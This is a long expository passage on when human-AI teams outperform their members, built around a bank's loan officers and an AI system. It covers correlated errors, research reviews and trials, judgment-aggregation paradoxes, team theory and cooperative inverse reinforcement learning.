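The argument is sound, and Bansal and colleagues built on it by training models to maximise the team's payoff, with a simulated human who followed the threshold. But the team's actual payoff fell on both of their real-world credit datasets.

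### Why shared errors limit the gain

If the officers' errors were independent of the AI system's, the officers would be wrong on 20% of the system's 120 errors, the same rate as for all files. Both would then be wrong on 24 files, and a perfect choice between their answers would get 976 right. In the example, both are wrong on 70 files, perhaps because a good forgery fools them both. Their errors are positively correlated, which lowers the number of files the team could get right by 46.

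Signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, gives a formula for the loss. Suppose each judge forms an impression of how genuine the papers look. The judge's sensitivity, d, is the difference between their average impressions of genuine and forged papers, divided by the standard deviation of the random noise in those impressions. In this example, the officer's sensitivity is 1.5 and the AI system's is 2.0.

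The best way to combine two judges with independent noise is to multiply each impression by that judge's sensitivity and add the results. The gap between the averages is then d₁² + d₂², and the standard deviation of the noise is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives

d = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = √6.25 = 2.5.

If the noise in the two impressions has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

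d = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

The last column below assumes equal numbers of genuine and forged papers and equally costly errors.

| Who decides | Correlation | Sensitivity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | | 1.50 | 77% |
| AI system alone | | 2.00 | 84% |
| Both | 0 | 2.50 | 89% |
| Both | 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% |
| Both | 0.50 | 2.08 | 85% |
| Both | 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% |

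At a correlation of 0.75, the officer contributes nothing, although she is a fairly good judge. This break-even correlation is the ratio of the two sensitivities, 1.5/2.0, so a weaker partner must be more independent to help. Above that point, the formula again gives a gain, but only by counting the officer's opinion slightly *against* the papers she favours, which no bank is likely to do.

Groups of people also gain less from voting when their members' errors overlap. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined the answers of individuals who had worked without AI into committees that decided by majority vote. The individuals were right 67.8% of the time on average and the committees 70.5%. If the individuals' errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%.

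The errors of two AI systems may overlap even more than those of a human and an AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared errors on 3,957 questions of the kind people face when checking AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, errors correlated at 0.41 between human committees and models, and at 0.60 between two models from different companies. (The figure for the bank example is 0.35.) A bank that replaces its officers with a second AI system may therefore get a second opinion that is more accurate but less useful as a check.

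### Why no rule is safe without data

To use the formula, someone must know how accurate each judge is and how much their errors overlap. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that there is no safe way to combine the judgments without that knowledge, such as by averaging the two members' estimates or following whichever member is more confident.

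The theorem assumes that each member gives a calibrated probability. For example, of all the files that the officer gives an 80% chance of being genuine, 80% are. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. It is reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate member in any possible set of cases. Under these definitions, a reliable strategy must always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

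An invented set of 200 files shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Files | Officer's probability of genuine papers | AI system's probability | Actually genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 80 | 40% | 40% | 40 |

Both members are calibrated. Of the 100 files to which the officer gives an 80% chance of being genuine, 80 are genuine, and of the 100 to which she gives 40%, 40 are. The same is true of the AI system. Either member alone, accepting papers with a probability above 50%, gets 140 of the 200 files right. The two disagree on 40 files, all of them forged. Following the more confident member means accepting all 40, so that rule gets only 120 files right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% for each of the 40, so it also accepts them and gets 120 right.

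Each member's 80% figure holds across all of that member's files, but not across those where the other member disagrees. Someone who had studied past files would have noticed that disagreement meant forgery. Rejecting those 40 sets would have brought the team to 160, which is synergy. But that rule would fail at a bank where disagreement meant something else, so each bank has to learn its own rule from its records.

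The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict that teams usually fail. It also leaves one safe arrangement, in which one member decides everything and the other steps in only when certain. An officer could step in, for example, if she rang the employer named on a payslip and learned that no such company existed. Being 95% confident would not be enough, because she might be wrong much more than 5% of the time when she disagrees with the system. Peng and colleagues say that other methods of combining predictions succeed if the members' judgments are independent, or if there is data on how their predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes.

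A new AI system comes without such data. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who doesn't know how good an AI's estimates are can still be sure that giving them some weight will improve on her own. In their basic model, she can be sure if and only if

γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. If the errors are negatively correlated, any useful AI meets the condition. If they are positively correlated, the condition gets harder to meet as her estimates get better, because v shrinks. Meeting the condition guarantees only augmentation.

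Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. So the bank should test a new system on files with known answers before its officers rely on it, especially if the officers are good.

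### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues provided the usual baseline in 2024 by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g). On average, as in the bank example, the teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than their better member (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

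The average combines two opposite patterns. Teams did better than either member alone when the human was the better member (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same set-up on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, humans alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

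Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People's reluctance to change their answers may also explain part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If people mostly keep their first answer, the team's score stays near the human's. A few good changes of mind then produce synergy if the human is the stronger member, but not if the AI is far ahead.

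By late 2026 the AI is often more accurate than the people it works with, and as it improves, they have a harder time improving on its decisions by overriding it. Suppose the bank's next system judges 950 of the 1,000 sets of papers correctly, and the officers also misjudge 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. The officers would then disagree with it on 170 sets and be right on only 10 of them. To produce synergy, more than half of their overrides would have to be on those 10.

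For the newest review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again beat humans alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and again fell short of their better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the two reviews overlap, so the second does not show that teams have become worse. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are still the closer comparison for an ordinary credit score. The 2026 figures are closer for a language model that reads the applicant's papers.

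In the newer experiments, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with the human alone or with the better of the two working alone. Teams also gained more over the human alone when the AI gave explanations, a pattern the 2024 review had not found. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have missed papers or misread figures, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems in it were probably weaker than those a bank can use now.

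The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how many of its members' correct answers a team can fail to use. Committees of three online workers answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and one of the models answered 65.3% correctly. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried many ways of using confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers to each question. Even when they picked the best method for each set-up after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better member.

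The researchers also tried helping the humans in advance. In one arrangement, a model split each question into smaller ones and suggested answers. The committees' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions that this model got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, making them less useful as a check on the model. The committee members were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that left models room to improve, so the figures don't carry over to loan officers. But a bank that judged a new screen design only by its officers' overall accuracy could likewise miss a drop in how many of the system's errors they caught.

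### Pooling separate judgments

In most of these teams, the human saw the AI's answer and then decided. A bank can instead collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a rule. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reviews older research on human groups that supports keeping the judgments separate. Pooling independent judgments improves accuracy, but when people see each other's answers, their answers become more alike, and they become more confident and more often wrong as a group.

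In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses by physicians and five language models on written descriptions of 2,133 medical cases. Each physician or model gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate that physician or model had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the most points came first in the pooled list.

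Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Yet adding a single physician improved every model's results, and mixed groups beat groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in about a third of those cases an individual physician had listed it. The models also agreed more with each other than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

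This is synergy with the AI as the stronger member, but the study's relevance to a bank is limited in two ways. First, it pooled diagnoses that physicians had already entered on an online platform and used models from 2023 and early 2024, so nobody has shown that a clinic would get the same gain with current models. Second, diagnosis has tens of thousands of possible answers. Wrong diagnoses are spread across them while correct ones match, so a vote can separate the two. But when the only answers are "genuine" and "forged", two judges who are both wrong always agree.

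*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a "hybrid confirmation tree" for questions with two possible answers. A human and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human decides without seeing either answer. The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The tree was more accurate than giving a human AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

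The advantage came from how each method handled disagreement. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second human independently agreed with a correct AI 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong, because people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second human rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gains from using a second human outweighed the losses.

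Applied to the 180 disagreements at the bank, these rates give the following scores out of 1,000, counting the 750 files that both members judge correctly:

| Arrangement | AI right (130 files) | AI wrong (50 files) | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer receives advice | 44 correct | 40 correct | 834 |
| Second officer breaks the tie | 92 correct | 24 correct | 866 |
| AI system alone | 130 correct | 0 correct | 880 |

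The tiebreak does better than advice but worse than the system alone. To beat the system, the second officer would have to settle more than 130 of the 180 disagreements (72%) correctly. The bank could improve its chances by giving the tiebreaks to its most experienced officers, but it would also have to pay for 180 extra judgments. The method fails if officers barely do better than chance. In the one task where humans were right only 51% of the time, spotting fake hotel reviews, the tiebreak did worse than advice with explanations.

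### A trial in working clinics

Few studies of human-AI teams at work are as large as MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that published its final results in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

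The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not substantially worse on this measure. It does not establish the 12% reduction listed first among the latest findings in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, since chance could easily explain the difference between 82 cancers with AI and 93 without.

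The benefits were clearer on other measures. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in each group received a clear result. Lund University also reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The detection figure counts cancers found at screening as a share of those found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so every additional cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have made the woman ill.

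MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show synergy. It compared the team with Sweden's existing arrangement, which is the most useful comparison for a health service deciding whether to adopt the AI. Unlike most experiments, it used the AI to divide up the work as well as to give advice, and the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues links dividing the work to better results.

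### Choosing the benchmark

Comparing a team only with the human can make the team look good even when the AI alone would do better. Of the 1,955 comparisons in that review, only 171 came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. A bank that reports its officers are 7 percentage points more accurate with AI may have a team like the one in the example, which is less accurate than the AI alone.

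Augmentation can still be the right standard. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the bank must keep a human in the decision, it should compare the team with other arrangements that include one, such as two officers or a tiebreak, and it should name these alternatives before it sees any scores.

Choosing perfectly between the members sets an upper limit on the team's score, but the team can achieve synergy without reaching it. In the example, a team that scores 900 has achieved synergy, even though the limit is 930. When the two members' scores are close, the one that comes out ahead in a small sample may only have been lucky, which would make comparing the team with that score unfair. The regulator can avoid this by using half of the files to find the better member and the other half to compare that member with the team.

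### When refused loans have no outcome

Judgments about repayment are harder to score than judgments about papers, because a refused loan has no outcome to check. This was less of a problem in MASAI, because the researchers could also look for cancers in women whose screening results were clear.

Suppose officers override the AI system's recommendation on repayment 60 times. In 20 cases they grant a loan that the system would have refused, and 12 of those borrowers repay. In the other 40 they refuse a loan that it would have granted, and nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. Between 12 and 52 of the overrides could therefore be right, so the team could have made anywhere from 36 fewer correct decisions than the system alone to 44 more. If the bank counts only the 20 loans whose outcomes it can see, it finds a 60% success rate and may conclude that its officers decide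 better than the system.

The bank could narrow this range by granting a small random share of the loans the team would refuse, say one in 20, and counting each result 20 times. This costs money and can harm people who borrow more than they can repay, so the bank should limit it to small loans. The bank could instead check whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan from another lender. But applicants who found another lender are probably better risks than those who didn't, and their loans may have had different terms. If neither method is possible, the bank should publish the whole range.

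### Errors that fall on one group

A single score can also hide who bears the errors. Return to the 60 overrides of the system's judgments on papers, and suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants belong to one group and 200 to another:

| | Larger group (800) | Smaller group (200) |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 712 right (89%) | 168 right (84%) |
| Right overrides | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong overrides | 10 | 25 |
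| Team | 722 right (90%) | 148 right (74%) |

The team's total is 870, as before. Officers improved the results for the larger group and made them much worse for the smaller one. A bank that saw only the total might decide that human oversight was worth ten fewer correct answers. By the rule about overrides, this team has synergy for four-fifths of its applicants, while the others would be better off if no officer looked at their papers.

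The reverse can also happen when officers correct a system that treats one group badly but lose some accuracy elsewhere. Research on joint performance rarely tests for either effect. Zöller and colleagues did not design their study to examine fairness. They warn that language models have repeated false racial beliefs about medicine, which pooling might reduce or amplify.

Even the table by groups counts accepting forged papers and rejecting genuine ones together as errors. If all 25 wrong overrides in the smaller group rejected genuine papers, 25 people lost loans they would have received had the system decided alone. If the overrides accepted forged papers, the bank bore the loss. The regulator therefore needs separate counts of the two errors in each group for the officers alone, the AI system alone and the team.

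## Checking whether the team's judgments are consistent

An error count treats each of the lending team's judgments separately, but the judgments are linked. The bank's rule requires the team to grant a loan if the applicant can repay and the papers are genuine. If the team accepts that both conditions are met but refuses the loan, at least one of its three judgments is wrong, and the regulator can see this without re-examining the file.

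A single decision maker needs consistent views because its actions are supposed to follow from them. Suppose a bank's team records that a loan applicant can repay and that the applicant's papers are genuine, but then records a refusal. We can't predict from this record what the team will do with the next such applicant, and any reason the bank gives for this refusal will contradict the team's own findings.

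Consistency also depends on the team's earlier decisions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. Those votes limit what it can consistently say in September, when it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The lending team is in a similar position if it has accepted one employer's payslips as genuine and another applicant brings an identical one.

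A team's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's own judgments are consistent. No member then has a contradiction to fix, whereas a person who notices that she has contradicted herself can change one of her answers.

### Two officers and an AI system

Suppose two officers and an AI system each judge the same application, and the majority settles every question.

| | Can repay? | Papers genuine? | Grant the loan? |
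|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second officer | yes | no | no |
| AI system | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member applies the bank's rule correctly, yet the team accepts both conditions and refuses the loan. This can happen because a different majority accepts each condition, and only the first officer accepts both.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found the same pattern in courts with several judges. When the judges vote on each question separately, a majority may find that there was a valid contract and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority may also find that the defendant is not liable.

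Accurate members don't prevent it. Suppose each member is right about each condition 80% of the time, all errors are independent, and the applicant meets both conditions. The dilemma arises if one member accepts both conditions (a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), another accepts only repayment (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) and the remaining one accepts only the papers (also 0.16). There are six ways to assign these judgments to three members, so the chance is

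6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.098.

About one qualified applicant in ten would get a contradictory result, even though the majority is right about each condition 90% of the time.

Adding members can make inconsistent majority judgments almost certain or very rare, depending on how accurate the members are. List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* works out when each happens. Suppose a bank polls hundreds of AI models that are each right 60% of the time on each condition for a loan, with independent errors. For a qualified applicant, about 60% of the models accept that the applicant will repay and about 60% accept the papers, but only about 36% accept both (0.6 × 0.6). The majority will nearly always accept each condition but refuse the loan. If the models are right 80% of the time, about 64% accept both, and the contradiction becomes very rare.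 The threshold is an accuracy of about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

Real models share many of their errors, so they disagree less often than this calculation assumes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found the same in simulated panels, where dependence between the advisers hid disagreement that independent advisers would have shown. The paper recommends recording how the votes split before combining them. At the bank, this means keeping each member's answer to each question, because a file with only the final decision would not show the dilemma.

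### One officer and one AI system

A team of two can't settle disagreements by majority, so a bank may assign each question to one member instead. Suppose the AI system decides the question about repayment and the officer decides the one about the papers, but each also has a view on the other's question.

| | Can repay? | Papers genuine? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | no | yes | no |
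| AI system | yes | no | no |
| Team | yes (AI system decides) | yes (officer decides) | yes |

The team's answers are consistent, but it grants a loan that both members would refuse. If it refused the loan because both members would, it would contradict its own findings on the two conditions. The same can happen by majority vote when there are three conditions. Da Silva describes a committee that adopts a pay cut this way, though every member opposes it. Such cases raise the question of who could be blamed for a decision no member supported.

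A decision that both members oppose may still be the right one. Suppose each member is right 95% of the time on its own question and 70% of the time on the other's. Suppose also that all errors are independent, that the two conditions are unrelated, and that each is as likely to hold as not before anyone looks. When the AI system accepts repayment and the officer doubts it, the odds that the applicant can repay are

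(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 8 to 1,

or 89%. The same calculation gives 89% for the papers. The chance that both conditions hold is 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%, so the team should probably grant the loan. But if each member is right only 75% of the time on its own question, the chance of each condition falls to 56% and the chance of both to 32%. Then the team should refuse, even though each condition probably holds.

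Nor is the conflict a coincidence of this file. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved that when questions are linked as the bank's are, no rule can do all of the following:

- handle every combination of consistent individual judgments;
- give at least two members the final word on at least one question each;
- accept whatever all members accept; and
- always produce consistent judgments for the team.

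Their example is a committee on global warming. Half its members are experts on whether emissions have passed a threshold, and the other half on whether passing it would cause warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other. If the committee accepts the experts' answer to each question, its findings imply warming, even though every member denies it.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the AI system estimates a 90% chance of repayment and a 10% chance that the papers are genuine, while the officer estimates 10% and 90%. Neither can give more than a 10% chance to both conditions holding. But if the team takes each figure from the member in charge of that question, it gets 90% for each condition, which implies at least an 80% chance that both hold.

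Dietrich and List offer several remedies. One member can defer to the other. If the officer adopts the AI system's answer on repayment, she now favours the loan, and there is no unanimous refusal to overrule. Only one of the two has to defer. A member can also abstain. The AI system would then estimate repayment and give no opinion on the papers. It could still oppose the loan if it estimated that the applicant couldn't repay, but otherwise it would have to give no opinion on the loan either. A third remedy is to give members unrelated questions, which the bank can't do because every loan depends on both repayment and the papers.

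The bank loses information when the officer or the AI system defers or abstains. For example, the officer may doubt that the applicant will repay because the employer told her by phone that the applicant's job ends in March. The bank would be foolish to make her ignore this just because repayment is not her question. The officer and the AI system should therefore exchange evidence, as they did over the mismatched payslip, before either settles a question. Each can then defer to the other's final answer without its own evidence going unused.

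### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. They assumed a team of at least two members, at least two separate questions, and a further question about whether both answers are yes. They also assumed that every member's own judgments are complete and consistent. The rule for combining them has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of such judgments, so the bank can't exclude awkward files.
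- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments. If the second officer and the AI system exchanged answers, the team's answers would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The team's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. If two votes out of three settle repayment, two out of three also settle the papers and the loan.

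The team's judgments have to be complete (it answers every question), consistent (it never accepts both a statement and its opposite) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). List and Pettit proved that no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

The lending example contains most of the proof. The statements "The applicant can repay", "The papers are genuine" and "The applicant fails at least one condition" each have exactly two supporters. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who the supporters are, and systematicity makes it irrelevant which statement they support, so the team has to accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, so it contradicts itself again by holding that the applicant can't repay and also meets both conditions. For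 larger teams with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who rejects everything, and the argument stays the same.

The theorem is less interesting for a team of one officer and one AI system. If one would grant the loan and the other would refuse it, they are tied, and a rule that treats them alike can't choose. Dietrich and List's result is more informative about pairs because it doesn't require the rule to treat the members alike.

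List and Pettit find anonymity compelling for a committee, but a bank doesn't have to give its software an equal vote. Unequal votes don't necessarily help, though. If the first officer has 40% of the vote, the second 35% and the AI system 25%, any two of them can still outvote the third, so every result is the same as with equal votes. In a team of three, the weights change the results only when one member has at least half the vote, and a member with more than half decides everything.

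### The ways out and what they cost

Since no rule meets every requirement, a bank has to decide which one to give up.

The team can **decide the conditions first**. The members vote on repayment and on the papers, and the bank's rule turns the two results into a decision. The team gives up systematicity, because nobody votes on the loan itself. In the three-member example, the team grants a loan that two members oppose.

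List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which questions come first. The bank's lending rule mostly settles this, but an experienced officer may first feel that the application as a whole is wrong and then look for the condition it fails. The method also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If the second officer wants the loan refused, she can say that the applicant can't repay, although she thinks he can. The team then votes two to one that he can't repay and refuses the loan, and the file records a finding that most members don't believe.

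The bank can instead **decide the outcome only**. Each member applies the rule privately and votes on the loan. The team can't contradict itself because it has no view on the conditions, but it also has no reason to give the applicant. If the bank tells him that he can't repay, or that his papers are forged, either way it is stating something that two of the three members reject.

The two methods also differ in accuracy. These are the shares of correct decisions if the three members are each right 80% of the time on each condition, with independent errors:

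| Applicant | Conditions first | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Fails one condition | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Fails both conditions | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Deciding the conditions first is much more accurate than voting on the outcome for applicants who should get a loan, and slightly less accurate for those who shouldn't. If half the applicants qualify and the rest fail one condition, deciding the conditions first is better unless a bad loan costs the bank more than four times as much as a wrong refusal. If fewer than one in five qualify, voting on the outcome is better even when both errors cost the same.

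*Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* reaches the same kind of general conclusion, that deciding the conditions first is clearly superior if the group wants to be right for the right reasons, while voting on the outcome is sometimes more reliable if any reasons will do. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) argue that we often want the reasons to be correct too, and favour the procedure based on reasons. This seems right for lending, because an applicant who knows the real reason for a refusal can correct a mistaken payslip or apply for a smaller loan.

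The remaining option that banks commonly use is to **give one member the final say**, which abandons anonymity. If the officer can overrule the AI system on repayment, on the papers and on the loan, the team's three answers are hers, and they are consistent if and only if she is. The AI system may have changed her mind, and her answers may be better for it, but the rule for combining judgments only copies hers. If the regulator finds a year of perfectly consistent files from such a team, this is evidence that the officer reasons consistently, but it gives no reason to think that the team has a view of its own. Whether consistency would make any team a real agent is a separate question.

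Giving one member the final say on the loan alone doesn't even make the team's judgments consistent. If majority votes decide the two conditions and the second officer decides the loan, the team again accepts both conditions but refuses the loan. List and Pettit describe someone with more limited authority, who steps in only when the votes conflict and whose decisions members can appeal. A credit manager could do this job, as long as the manager has to change one of the conflicting answers and give a reason.

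Giving the AI system the final say works only if the system is consistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, on the same questions in logically equivalent wordings. Without worked examples, the model was consistent on 86% of the items in propositional logic, which concerns words such as "and", "or" and "if", but on only 50% of those with stacked negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Reasoning before answering helped with negation but caused new failures with words such as "all" and "some". Newer models may do better, but the bank can test its own by asking the same question about the papers in several wordings. List and Pettit assumed that every member is consistent, so a member that fails this test adds a problem that their theorem doesn't cover.

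Banks could also refer to someone else every file on which the members disagree, but this gives up completeness. With three linked questions, List and Pettit's safe threshold for accepting an answer is more than two thirds of the votes, so a team of three has to be unanimous. Three independent members who are each right 80% of the time agree about a condition in only 52% of cases, so the bank would have to refer many files.

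Finally, the members could talk until their views are closer. They only need to agree enough that they can be lined up with everyone who says yes on one side and everyone who says no on the other, in the same order for every question. Suppose the first officer accepts both conditions, the second accepts only repayment and the AI system accepts neither. The majority's answers then match those of the second officer, who is in the middle, so they are consistent. Members can be lined up this way when they differ mainly in how strict they are. But a bank combines humans with AI because they notice different things, and no such order exists when the officer notices forged stamps and the AI system notices irregular income.

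Forcing agreement can also make judgments worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had panels of AI judges assess debates under four procedures. Final accuracy was lowest when the judges had to reach a consensus. But deliberation helped when the panels were diverse, so the bank might let its members exchange arguments but still collect their answers separately.

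### Members with one shared payoff

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, which treats several members as one decision maker without having them vote. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes their 1972 definition of a team: "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Radner (2018) adds that the members have common beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. This is much stricter than the usual definitions of a human-AI team, which require a common goal but allow members to have other interests.

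The aim of the theory is to find the best set of rules, one for each member, specifying what that member should do for every piece of information it might receive. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, describe a central authority that works out in advance what message each member should send and what action each should take to maximise the joint payoff. Members have no reason to depart from the plan because they all want the same result. The team counts as one decision maker in the sense that a single planner, with one set of beliefs and one goal, could have chosen everything its members do.

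The discursive dilemma doesn't arise here because the planner doesn't tally anyone's conclusions. The officer and the AI system started from the same beliefs, so if only the officer doubts repayment, the two must have seen different evidence. The planner's rules determine how to use that evidence.

A shared goal doesn't guarantee that the members find the best rules. Suppose 10 of 100 files contain forgeries, and the AI system could recognise 8 of them. If it flags those 8 and the officer checks flagged files, the team catches all 8. But suppose the AI system flags files at random and the officer has learned to ignore flags. Checking randomly flagged files wouldn't help, and neither would flagging accurately while she ignores the flags. The team is stuck until someone changes both rules at once, even though its members share a goal. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008)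 uses Radner's term for such a set of rules, "person-by-person maximal", which means that no member could improve the result alone.

### Reducing a human and a robot to one actor

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Both start with the same beliefs about what that might be, but only the human then learns what it is. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

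One of their examples shows how acting as part of a pair differs from acting well alone. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. On her own, she would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that expected her to act this way would infer that she preferred paperclips, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, she shows the robot that she values them almost equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own work is worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more. An officer does something similar when she writes a fuller explanation than a file needs because the AI system will learn from it.

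Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that anyone looking for the best pair of strategies can treat the game as a problem for a single actor. That problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which one actor makes a series of choices without seeing everything that matters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates the construction, which works like this:

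1. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know the human's goal.
2. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human. The rule gives an action for every goal she might have.
3. The human follows the rule for the goal she actually has.
4. The coordinator sees what she did and revises its estimate of her goal.

For every pair of strategies in the original game, the coordinator has a strategy that earns the same total reward. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals, so 10 world states and 3 goals give 30. The number of choices available to the coordinator grows faster as goals are added, because each choice combines a robot action with a rule that assigns a human action to every goal. If the human has two possible actions, there are 2³ = 8 such rules for 3 goals and 2¹⁰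 = 1,024 for 10 goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the single-actor problem may still be very hard to solve.

The coordinator is a device for calculation. No one in the game fills that role, and the human still has information that the coordinator lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that finding the best pair of strategies doesn't ensure that a real human and robot will follow them. The result describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her goal.

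### Where real teams break the assumptions

The lending team could fail to match this model in several ways.

| Assumption | How the lending team can break it |
|---|---|
| Both members have the same payoff | The bank pays the officer by the number of files she closes |
| Both start from the same beliefs | The AI system learned from loans made before a recession, and the officer expects more defaults |
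| Only the human's goal is private | The officer has spoken to the employer, and the AI system has account data she never opens |
| The goal stays the same | The bank tightens its lending policy in June |
| The members coordinate in advance | After an update, a high score means high risk instead of low risk |
| Both carry out their strategies | The officer is too tired by the afternoon to read the queries |

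Some of these failures make the calculation harder but still possible. If each member has private evidence about the applicant, a coordinator can still assign rules to both, but the hidden state must include everything each has observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simplification requires the human's goal to be the only private information. The bank can get closer to their model by having the officer and the AI system record their evidence where both can use it.

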